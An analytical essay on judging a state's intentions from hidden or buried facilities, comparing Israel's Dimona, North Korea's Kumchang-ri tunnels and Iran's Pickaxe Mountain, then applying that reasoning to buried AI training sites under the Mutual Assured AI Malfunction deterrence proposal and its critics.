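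American estimates became less accurate after the visits began. An interagency report of 2 December 1960, published in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024), said that the project would include a separation plant. It is the only known American intelligence report of the time to say so without qualification. After the first visit, the CIA's *The Outlook for Israel* (October 1961) said that Israel "may have decided" on a weapons programme. By 1964, analysts thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided, according to *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012).

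The analysts wrongly assumed that a separation plant would need a new decision and about two years of building, which they expected to detect. Each visit that found nothing seemed to confirm that Israel had not begun. But finding nothing is strong evidence only if the visit would probably have detected a plant that was there. Suppose officials initially put the chance of a hidden plant at two in three. If a visit had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 29 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the estimate should fall only to 64 per cent. The American teams had one hurried day and no measurements of their own, and the six-storey plant was underground, so their chance of detecting it was probably much nearer to 10 per cent than they thought.

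Israel's claim that Dimona was a textile plant was discredited within months, but its claim that the site was for research lasted for years. The research story was partly true, since the reactor could be used for research, and Israel let visitors in to see it. A false cover story is strong evidence of a weapons purpose once exposed. Until then it may mislead people, especially if the owner can support it by showing visitors the site.

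### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States. After that, a hidden reactor or separation plant would have been its obvious way to keep making bomb material. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea was building one at a huge underground site it was excavating at Kumchang-ri, a village about 40 kilometres north-west of Yongbyon.

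The public evidence was circumstantial. The site was large, secret and close to the country's main nuclear centre. It also had an electric substation and dams under construction. A reactor needs power and cooling water, but so do many factories. Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, thought the news stories came from intelligence officials who leaked information to influence American policy.

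North Korea at first refused access on terms the United States would accept. An American delegation held twelve hours of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998, but a State Department spokesman said "wide gaps" remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* (another spelling of Kumchang-ri) reports that North Korean officials said the tunnels were for storing food and that a look inside would cost $300 million. They later said only that the site served national security and was not nuclear.

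The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States promised a pilot project to help it grow potatoes. North Korea also received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, through the World Food Programme and other organisations. The United States insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian, the Arms Control Association reported, but the food was worth about as much as the cash North Korea had originally demanded.

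The bargaining was hard to interpret. A government hiding a reactor inside a mountain would be unlikely to sell access to it, so an offer to sell access is some evidence that there is nothing to find. But a government with something to hide might still make the offer and ask for a sum it expected the other side to refuse, or use the months of negotiation to clear the site. Paying for access also has a drawback, because a poor state that receives food for opening an empty tunnel has less reason to dispel suspicion about the next one.

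#### What the visitors found

Fourteen American officials and technical experts visited North Korea from 18 to 24 May 1999 and spent three days at the site. Their official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes much better conditions than the Americans had at Dimona. The team decided how to conduct the visit, measured and filmed every underground area at the main complex, and crossed the tunnels several times. It saw no sign that North Korea was concealing any part of the site. Digging was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment there.

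The lack of equipment at Kumchang-ri was weaker evidence than it sounds, because an unfinished nuclear plant would have been as empty as an unfinished warehouse. State Department spokesman James Rubin said on 28 May that the site had not reached the stage where any relevant equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999).

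The layout of the tunnels was a better index, in Jervis's terms, than their emptiness. According to FAS's summary of their report, the experts based their main finding on the size and configuration of the underground area, which they judged unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor and poorly designed for a separation plant. North Korea had nine months between the first news stories and the visit, long enough to remove machinery, but changing the layout of a cavern without leaving fresh traces would have been much harder.

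A second team visited Kumchang-ri in May 2000 and found the same extensive, empty and unfinished tunnels, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The visits could not establish what North Korea had meant to do with the site. The American experts thought it could still hold a nuclear plant one day if it were substantially changed, and critics made a similar point. The experts also did not rule out that North Korea had planned some other nuclear use. Visiting one mountain could not reveal what was inside the others. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the Americans had good reason to distrust its government even though they were wrong about this site.

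### When a state buries almost everything

Quinones, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, had warned against jumping to conclusions before anyone visited Kumchang-ri. On his trips to North Korea he had seen how heavily it relied on underground facilities for many purposes. American bombing during the Korean War had given it reason to dig, and much of its military was underground.

This creates a base-rate problem: a clue is weak if most sites that share it have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 large underground sites, 5 of them for making nuclear weapons. A tunnel picked at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of being one of the 5, and knowing that it is deep doesn't change that.

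More specific clues help, though less than analysts might expect. Suppose 80 per cent of the nuclear sites are very large, have power and water and stand near a known nuclear centre, but only 2 per cent of the others do. These features would pick out 4 nuclear sites and about 20 others. A site with all of them is 33 times as likely to be nuclear as a random tunnel, but the chance is still only about one in six. Those odds would make it sensible to ask for a visit, but bombing the site would be reckless.

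Secrecy is almost no evidence that a site is nuclear in a country that hides most of its military sites. If North Korea would hide 95 per cent of its nuclear sites and 90 per cent of its other military ones, learning that a tunnel is secret raises the probability that it is nuclear from about 17 per cent to between 17 and 18. The food-storage story is weak evidence for the same reason, since a government that won't discuss its command posts or arms factories would probably give a false account of those too.

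The false story about Dimona was revealing because Israel was fairly open with the United States about its other nuclear work. North Korea told outsiders very little about anything, so its story about Kumchang-ri was less revealing. A lie about a suspected weapons site is stronger evidence when the government rarely lies about sites that have nothing to do with the bomb. Analysts can estimate how often it does so only from sites whose purpose they have already confirmed, and North Korea had let them confirm very few.

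| | Dimona | Kumchang-ri |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness | Reactor above ground, separation plant beneath | Large tunnel complex in rock |
| Secrecy | Works in plain view, purpose hidden | Purpose hidden, access refused until March 1999 |
| Cover story | Textile plant or metallurgical research, later peaceful reactor research | Food storage, later unspecified "national security" use |
| Inspection | Eight or nine short visits on Israel's terms, which missed the separation plant | Two visits, the first covering all the tunnels on American terms |
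| Truth | Plutonium for bombs | Empty and unfinished, intended use unknown |

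## Does digging deeper after an attack show fear or ambition?

American bombing in the Korean War gave North Korea its reason to dig, almost fifty years before visitors entered Kumchang-ri. Iran had a more recent reason to dig at Pickaxe Mountain, just south of its Natanz enrichment plant. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and before the end of the year Iran was building inside the mountain. Iran calls this self-protection, while its rivals suspect that it wants a safer place to make a bomb. Robert Jervis explained the reasoning behind both views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), calling the first the spiral model and the second the deterrence model.

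### Two accounts of why a rival builds

In the spiral model, neither side wants to attack. Each arms because it can't be sure of the other, and its precautions make the other feel less safe. Jervis added that a government that means no harm tends to assume its rival knows this. When the rival arms anyway, the government sees no reason for it to be afraid and concludes that it is hostile. The government then arms further, and the rival makes the same mistake. The way out is to make the rival less afraid, through restraint, concessions or openness.

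In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is building the means to do it. It looks for signs of weakness, and even a small concession may convince it that its opponent will give way on larger matters. The recommended response is to show strength early and stand firm even on issues that matter little in themselves.

Each response is dangerous if the other model is true. Threats give a frightened state more reason to arm and may start a war nobody wanted, while concessions give an expansionist state time and confidence. Jervis thought neither model was right in general. The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, and Hitler's Germany of a state that others should have deterred. He argued that people who seemed to be debating theories of conflict were mostly disagreeing about one country, in his day the Soviet Union.

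A government can act on one model while thinking the other more likely. Suppose that threatening a frightened Iran would do 6 units of harm and conciliating an expansionist Iran would do 10. Threats are the better choice if the chance that Iran is expansionist exceeds 37.5 per cent. A government that put the chance at 40 per cent would make threats even though it thought fear was the more likely explanation.

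### From the Natanz explosion to the threats against Pickaxe Mountain

The Iranian centrifuge assembly hall that exploded on 2 July 2020 stood above ground. That September Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, said Iran was building a replacement in the heart of the mountains near Natanz. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) quotes an interview in which Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, recalled Iran saying more broadly that it would "put everything in tunnels, inside a mountain". In April 2021 a second act of sabotage cut the power to the enrichment halls at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

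On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of air strikes on Iran, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that the United States did not strike Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the 2026 campaign.

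That campaign began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The first targets included command posts, air defences and missile sites, and the war later reached nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 17 June President Trump signed an interim agreement. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The agreement left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of talks (Arab News, *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program*, 2026).

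The truce lasted less than three weeks. According to Sutherland and Cleary's *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (2026), the war resumed on 7 July. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to keep talking (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026). That month he threatened to "take out" Pickaxe Mountain, and he returned to the subject in September, October and November.

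The talks continued quietly after the American midterm elections (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). But on 1 December 2026 Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to force an end to the American naval blockade of their ports (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026). The two countries therefore had no final agreement in early December, and the blockade had made the June promise about oil sales largely worthless.

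### The case for fear

The spiral model fits the order of events well. Within about ten weeks of somebody blowing up an above-ground workshop, Iran announced that it would build the replacement under rock. It had kept quiet about Fordow for years. A state that wanted a secret bomb plant would have had little reason to reveal which mountains it would be in.

Later events gave Iran more cause for fear. The strikes of June 2025 hit plants under inspection. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began but had to cancel, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has pointed out that Israel attacked one day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. An official in Tehran might well suspect that the agency's reports helped make the strikes possible.

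Iran gives much the same reason for keeping inspectors out. In September it called the demand for normal inspections during a war "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. In November it told the IAEA that talks about inspections could not resume while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran has an interest in making these arguments, but Trump does threaten its nuclear sites in public.

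### The case for ambition

Fear explains Iran's refusals since June 2025 better than it explains the lack of access before then. No inspector has ever entered Pickaxe Mountain. For nearly five years after Salehi's announcement, inspectors were still working inside Natanz and Fordow, and Iran could have shown them the new tunnels as well. Satellites had been watching the mountain since the work began, so the location was already known and only the contents were still secret.

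Iran has a partial legal defense. A hall that only assembles centrifuges contains no nuclear material, so the basic safeguards agreement does not clearly require Iran to report it or open it. Wider rules on access would have covered such a hall, but Iran stopped applying them in February 2021. The defense fails if the mountain is to hold an enrichment plant. Spencer Faragasso, a senior fellow at the Institute for Science and International Security, says in Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) that the institute thinks the complex is large enough for one.

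Iran's response to the 2021 sabotage is also hard to describe as protection, because enriching uranium to 60 per cent made nothing safer from saboteurs or bombs. It may have been meant to punish whoever ordered the sabotage, but it also brought Iran much closer to weapons-grade uranium. The machines damaged that April were already underground, and extra rock would not have saved them from a power failure. Fear therefore explains the digging only if Iran also expected air raids, which is easy to believe given the air strikes of 2025.

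The missing uranium is the most serious evidence for the deterrence model. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium is 440.9 kg. The agency counts about 42 kg at that level as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could supply about ten. Under its guidelines, the agency should check the stock every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for about seventeen months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors away. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel and that few people regard as suspicious.

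A frightened state might also hide this material, since it is what its enemies would most like to destroy. But a state that wanted only reactor fuel would be risking a lot to protect something it had little use for, unless it valued the stock as a bargaining chip.

### Why the order of events can't settle it

As the pooling model showed, both kinds of state dig when they expect air raids, so a tunnel dug after an attack doesn't reveal which kind built it. Evidence that Iran started digging before the explosion would be more informative. Images of drilling machines at Pickaxe in the spring of 2020, for example, would weaken the claim that the project was a response to the explosion. ISIS says only that work has been under way since at least 2020, which is too vague to establish which came first.

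The order of attack and digging is also misleading because of how attackers choose their targets. Suppose twenty states have disputed nuclear programmes, ten seeking bombs and ten seeking only fuel. Their rivals have some idea which is which, so they attack eight of the bomb-seekers and four of the fuel producers. All twelve then dig. An observer who took digging after an attack as a sign of innocence would be wrong about eight of the twelve.

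Najafi's point about cause and effect also depends on where the story starts. Iran is reacting to sabotage if it starts in July 2020, but the saboteurs are reacting to Iran if it starts in 2002, with the exposure of a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz. Iranians could go back further, to the bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Israelis could respond by citing the bomb programme that Iran was running in the early 2000s. Each side can find an earlier offence by the other, and each side's version may be accurate about the events it includes.

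Fear and ambition don't correspond neatly to civilian and weapons programmes. A state that has seen its air defences destroyed and its leader killed may want a nuclear weapon because it is afraid. The spiral model would then be right about the motive, but the site under the mountain could still be for weapons. Iran may even have dug in 2020 to protect a civilian programme, then changed its mind about the bomb after June 2025 without altering the tunnels.

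The motive would still matter to anyone deciding what to do. A government that wants a bomb out of fear might give it up in return for safety, whereas one that wants to dominate its neighbours would accept the safety and carry on in secret. Trump seems to have made up his mind. He told an interviewer in October that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon "because if they had it, they would use it", according to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), and for someone who believes that, it makes little difference why Iran is digging.

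### What is inside the mountain

Equipment would be better evidence of intent than excavation. In September, CSIS analysts judged that work at Pickaxe had moved from digging to what was probably construction inside the tunnels. They thought the site was "not yet capable of enrichment work", but said they did not know whether enrichment was its purpose (The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi*). Grossi had seen signs of movement in satellite images but had no concrete information about what was happening.

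According to Pape (2026), in *Trump Says He'll "Knock Out" Pickaxe Mountain*, the centrifuges that Israeli intelligence believes are in the mountain arrived after the June 2025 war. When a reporter asked Trump about this in July, he said "They may have, we don't have it on record", and added that centrifuges meant nothing without uranium to put in them. He was right to make that distinction, because any owner would move surviving machines to the safest place it had. Centrifuges in storage are therefore consistent with either fear or ambition, but setting them up to enrich the 60 per cent uranium further would point strongly to a bomb.

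A plant like that could be very small. Goldston's figure of 564 SWU for the whole stock comes to roughly 53 SWU per bomb. A single cascade of 164 first-generation centrifuges, at 0.8 SWU per machine, does about 131 SWU a year and could finish one bomb's worth in five months. A few rooms almost anywhere would be enough for this last step to weapons grade. Iran would need large halls like those at Pickaxe more for assembling centrifuges or enriching reactor fuel, so their size is weak evidence of a bomb plant. Outsiders would learn more by finding the uranium.

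Letting inspectors in would help answer both questions, but refusing them during a war proves little, since a fuel producer and a bomb-seeker would both refuse. The two would be easier to tell apart if the threats stopped, because only the bomb-seeker would still have a strong reason to refuse. The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. If Iran refused even steps that gave an attacker nothing useful, that would count against fear as the explanation.

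### Would Iran stop digging if the threats stopped?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state can show it is trustworthy to a rival with good reason to doubt it by making risky gestures of the right size. The gesture has to be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk, but too risky for a state that means to take advantage of the other side. He thought Gorbachev made such gestures in the late 1980s, when he withdrew from Afghanistan and cut Soviet forces in Europe without waiting for the West to reciprocate.

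Stopping work at Pickaxe could be a gesture of this kind for Iran. Whether it would reveal Iran's intentions depends on how likely an attack is. In the earlier invented values, protecting a site is worth 5 to a fuel producer and 20 to a bomb-seeker if an attack comes. Suppose also that a state gains 3 from sanctions relief and better relations if it stops digging.

| Chance of attack | What stopping costs a fuel producer | What stopping costs a bomb-seeker | Who stops |
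|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 | Both |
| 30% | 1.5 | 6 | Only the fuel producer |
| 70% | 3.5 | 14 | Neither |

With these numbers, a rival can infer a state's intentions from whether it keeps digging only if the chance of attack is between 15 and 60 per cent. Above 60 per cent, even a harmless state keeps digging. Below 15 per cent, stopping carries so little risk that a state seeking a bomb can stop too.

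The closest thing to a test was the truce of June 2026, in which Iran promised not to seek nuclear weapons and to "maintain the current status quo" of its nuclear programme. ISIS saw vehicles on the roads to the western tunnel entrances in satellite images from late June and inferred that work was continuing. It argued that the agreement should have stopped it. Faragasso called the site an insurance policy in case the talks failed, and said that Iran should halt construction as a sign of goodwill.

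The images slightly favour the deterrence model, but the test was poor. "Status quo" could mean that Iran must freeze all construction, or only that it must not go beyond what it was already doing. Less than two weeks had passed since the signing, and fighting had flared up in the Strait of Hormuz in the last days of June, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran pause strikes but disagree over next steps on talks* (2026). The danger had not passed, and Iran had little reason to think it had. Faragasso's phrase also fits the spiral model, since a state acting out of fear would want insurance too.

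Diluting the 60 per cent uranium would have been a much better gesture, because a country seeking a bomb would have lost years of work, while one producing fuel would have given up very little beyond a bargaining chip. Iran would also have had to show the material to somebody. It agreed in June to dilute the uranium, but in November the IAEA still could not say where it was. Because the war resumed so soon, nobody can tell whether Iran would have kept the promise.

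A slowdown in the digging can mislead as well. In October Pape reported that Iran had covered the tunnel entrances at Pickaxe with earth. On 26 November Trump said that the United States would "absolutely hit" the site in any new round of strikes, but that it had not seen "any real activity there" (The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*). If the work has stopped, it stopped after months of threats. A crew that expects bombs has good reason to seal the entrances and leave, whatever its government plans for the tunnels later. For Kydd's purposes, a pause is informative only if Iran could have kept digging in reasonable safety and chose not to.

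Kydd was less inclined than Jervis to attribute long conflicts to misunderstanding. In his models, states that want only security usually reassure each other eventually, so a rivalry that lasts for decades is some evidence that at least one side wants more than that. This gives the deterrence model some support in a dispute as old as Iran's with Israel and the United States, though it doesn't show which side is expansionist. This inference also assumes that each side has had chances to reassure the other without taking too much risk. Iran has had few since 2018, when the United States left a nuclear deal that Iran was still observing.

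To create such a chance, the United States and Israel would have to hold off attacking long enough for a frightened government to stop building safely. If the deterrence model is right, an ambitious government would spend those months finishing its work. The risk might be acceptable if the pause were short and Iran began by diluting some of the uranium under inspection. Trump is uninterested in a deal and still names Pickaxe Mountain as a target, so Iran would probably keep its tunnels whatever it wanted them for.

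## Would a buried AI training site be read as a bid for dominance?

Some American writers expect states to treat a rival's most advanced AI projects much as the United States has treated Iran's nuclear programme. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and thought a state that put its data centres underground would give its rivals a reason to worry.

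### Burial in the MAIM proposal

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before its rival's AI project is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. The possible measures range from covert cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. If every state expects such attacks, none should risk a bid for dominance.

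They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that began one a few months ahead of its rivals might gain a lead that nobody could close. As in nuclear breakout, ordinary research would turn into a decisive advantage before others could stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out the threat because training sites are exposed. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had accepted that a state protecting a bid for monopoly might bury its site anyway. They estimated that burial would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in all. They warned that "rumors alone can spark fears", and wanted states to agree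 not to fortify their sites.

This reading treats burial as a separating act in Spence's model, since only a state set on monopoly would accept the cost and delay. Hendrycks and Khoja make the inference more explicitly, writing that if a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency and talks, even after milder sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

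Much of the evidence of intent in that sentence is the refusal to be transparent, just as much of it at Fordow was the secrecy. The hardening is weaker evidence because it comes after the sabotage has begun, when a state with modest aims would also want to harden its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats help by forcing an aggressive rival to spend money on hardening, which leaves less for research. But if threats make states harden their sites, the hardening is partly evidence of the threats.

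### What digging would cost a state in a hurry

The cost of a buried AI training site would be weak evidence of a state's aims, because any state that can compete at the frontier of AI could probably afford one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US national income. A buried complex costing $300 billion over six years would take $50 billion a year, about 7 per cent of what those companies are spending.

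The delay is more informative, though it may be evidence against a bid for dominance. If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. A state with a lead of months would lose that lead if it waited four extra years for its main training site.

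In an invented example, a state that wants dominance values a training site at 1,000 if it is ready on time and survives, while a state that only wants dependable AI values it at 200. An attack would destroy a surface site but not a buried one, and burial costs an extra 40. The state seeking dominance loses more from delay because its rival catches up in the meantime, so a late site might be worth only 100 to it but 180 to the other state.

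The state that wants dependable AI then gets 140 from burying its site and 200 × (1 − *p*) from building on the surface, where *p* is the chance of attack, so it buries if *p* is above 30 per cent. The state seeking dominance gets 60 from burying and 1,000 × (1 − *p*) from building on the surface, so it buries only if *p* is above 94 per cent. If *p* is between 30 and 94 per cent, only the state that wants dependable AI buries, so a buried site would be evidence against a bid for dominance.

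The usual reading of burial, as a bid for dominance, would hold if the state seeking dominance lost little by waiting. If a late site were still worth 950 to that state, it would bury once the chance of attack passed 9 per cent, a much lower threshold than the other state's. It could lose little by waiting if AI progress turned out to be slow, if sabotage was holding everyone back, or if it trained its models on the surface in the meantime and kept the tunnel for the last and most provocative stage. It would also lose little if it already had a suitable cavern, as Iran said it did at Fordow.

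To judge a builder's intent, a rival would need to know what else the builder was doing. A state that buried its only large site would seem to be in no hurry. A state that kept training at full speed on the surface while it dug would seem less patient, though that state might only want a backup site.

#### Who already admits to wanting superintelligence

The owner of an enrichment plant can claim to want only reactor fuel, and rivals try to find out whether that is true. American AI companies are much more open about what they are building. All the major ones say they are aiming for superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion.

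A rival can tell that an American company wants very powerful AI whether or not the company buries its training site. It still needs to know whether the US government would use a lead in AI to dominate others. The government may not have decided that, and the depth of a building has little to do with it.

China's aims are less clear. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, discusses them in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He writes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. An American analyst who assumed that both countries' researchers shared this aim might mistake a buried Chinese data centre built for the army or a state cloud company for part of a rush to superintelligence.

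How an observer reads a buried site also depends on whether they believe in superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives about 70 per cent odds that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts 60 per cent on China acting forcefully enough to delay American AI by six months or more, and then 60 per cent on the United States backing down, which makes the probability of all three about 25 per cent. If Chinese leaders doubted that superintelligence would take away their power, they might see a buried American training site as one more hardened military site.

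### Silos or centrifuges?

Wohlstetter argued for protected missiles because they left neither side with a reason to strike first. Jason Ross Arnold describes a similar danger with AI in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Each government might expect its rival to attack if the rival thinks superintelligence is close, and conclude that it should attack first. Arnold doesn't propose hardening, but Wohlstetter's reasoning suggests it. If both countries' training sites could survive an attack, a government with an ambiguous warning could risk waiting for a clearer one.

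A missile that survives an attack in its silo lets its owner retaliate. A training site can't be used that way, and burying it would protect the project that the rival feared in the first place. If both sides hardened their sites, neither would gain an advantage by striking first, but the race would continue, and one side might be about to win it.

That makes a training site more like an enrichment plant than a silo. It protects a coming shift in power that the builder can't easily promise not to exploit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit itself not to use AGI for domination. Delaney considers one possible commitment, in which the United States gives its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule.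 He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A Chinese official would also have to believe that the AI actually had the rule.

The AI case could be worse than the nuclear one in one respect. A nuclear-armed state keeps its deterrent when a neighbour gets its first bomb, but MAIM is based on the assumption that superintelligence might cancel that deterrent, for example by making missile defence work.

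There are reasons to doubt that assumption. Delaney points out that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even a very good disarming attack might leave dozens of warheads intact. According to a commentary published by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, discussions of AGI generally leave out nuclear deterrence, even though at least the United States and Russia could, without AGI themselves, still devastate a country that had it. CNAS adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the money.

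If they are right, a government confident in its own second-strike force has less to fear from a rival's buried training site. It might still fall behind economically and in conventional weapons, which is serious, but it would have time to respond and little reason to start a war over the site. China's new missile silos could then do more to calm a dispute over American data centres than any change the United States made to the data centres.

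The comparison with silos also fits computers that run AI better than those that train it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued in May that data centres will connect the Pentagon's missile defences, drones and long-range weapons, and called data "a strategic asset", according to Fortune (2026). A site that air defences already depend on is more like a hardened command post. Destroying it would blind its owner, so protecting it removes one reason for an enemy to strike first.

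A rival would have difficulty telling a site that only runs finished models from one that trains new ones. Power use might help, since the Modern War Institute at West Point says that running a finished model takes about half as much power as a training facility needs. But a training site half the size would use the same amount, and many of the same chips can do either job. As with centrifuges, a rival that knew what equipment was inside still could not be sure how the owner would use it next year.

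### Could rivals see enough to judge?

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that states can't observe each other's AI progress well enough to know when to act. He expects them to watch computing power, chips and data centres, because those are the easiest to see, and to miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model it built using much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

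A false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. The United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a rush to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new design while watching building sites by satellite. Progress could also come too fast for analysts to follow, or be spread across a dozen laboratories in several countries.

A tunnel would make this worse because digging is much easier to see than a better algorithm. Analysts who knew little about a rival's progress would be tempted to judge it by the digging. That would be a poor measure, since a state could be close to superintelligence without digging at all, or still be years away after excavating a huge site inside a mountain.

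*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the related argument that MAIM lacks workable red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a response. MIRI does not object in principle to deterring the development of smarter-than-human AI, since it wants governments to halt it. A good red line is one that a state must cross to do the forbidden thing. Rivals must also be able to explain in advance where it lies and see when it is crossed.

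Fully automated AI research does badly on this test. AI takes over a researcher's work bit by bit, so a state could creep towards full automation without any single step that clearly justified an attack. MIRI also thinks it comes far too late, since a response would have to arrive in the short gap between useful automation and a decisive weapon. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. MIRI did not consider burial as a red line, but the same test can be applied to it:

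| Possible red line | Could a state build superintelligence without crossing it? | Could a rival see it crossed? | Could the rival explain it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Probably not | Poorly, and perhaps too late | Only loosely, because automation is gradual |
| Burying a training site | Yes, by building quickly on the surface | Often, from the excavation | Only after agreeing what counts as hardening |
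| Gathering very large numbers of AI chips | Only with much better algorithms | Better than the other two | Fairly well, as a number |

Burying an AI training site fails the most important requirement for a red line, because a state in a hurry could simply build above ground. Burial may be a useful warning sign, but a government that relied on it would focus on the wrong builders.

MIRI also argues that MAIM's plan for getting better information is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor, and here the state can't monitor it without the inspections. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, which MIRI thinks would look like blackmail.

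Sabotage might not achieve much either. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that in its writer's experience of war games, covert attacks by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it. If sabotage only delays a project, a state seeking dominance has even less reason to spend years burying its site to avoid it.

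#### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that states would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM. They also think recursive AI development would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

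They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Governments could start with vague limits and clarify them through talks, or through small acts of sabotage that show where the line is.

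This is a reasonable answer about deterrence, since a rival that doesn't know where the line is may well keep its distance. It is weaker about inference, because a vague line doesn't help the government that drew it decide whether a particular tunnel has crossed it. The purpose of a half-built cavern is also far less obvious than a cyberattack that blacks out a country.

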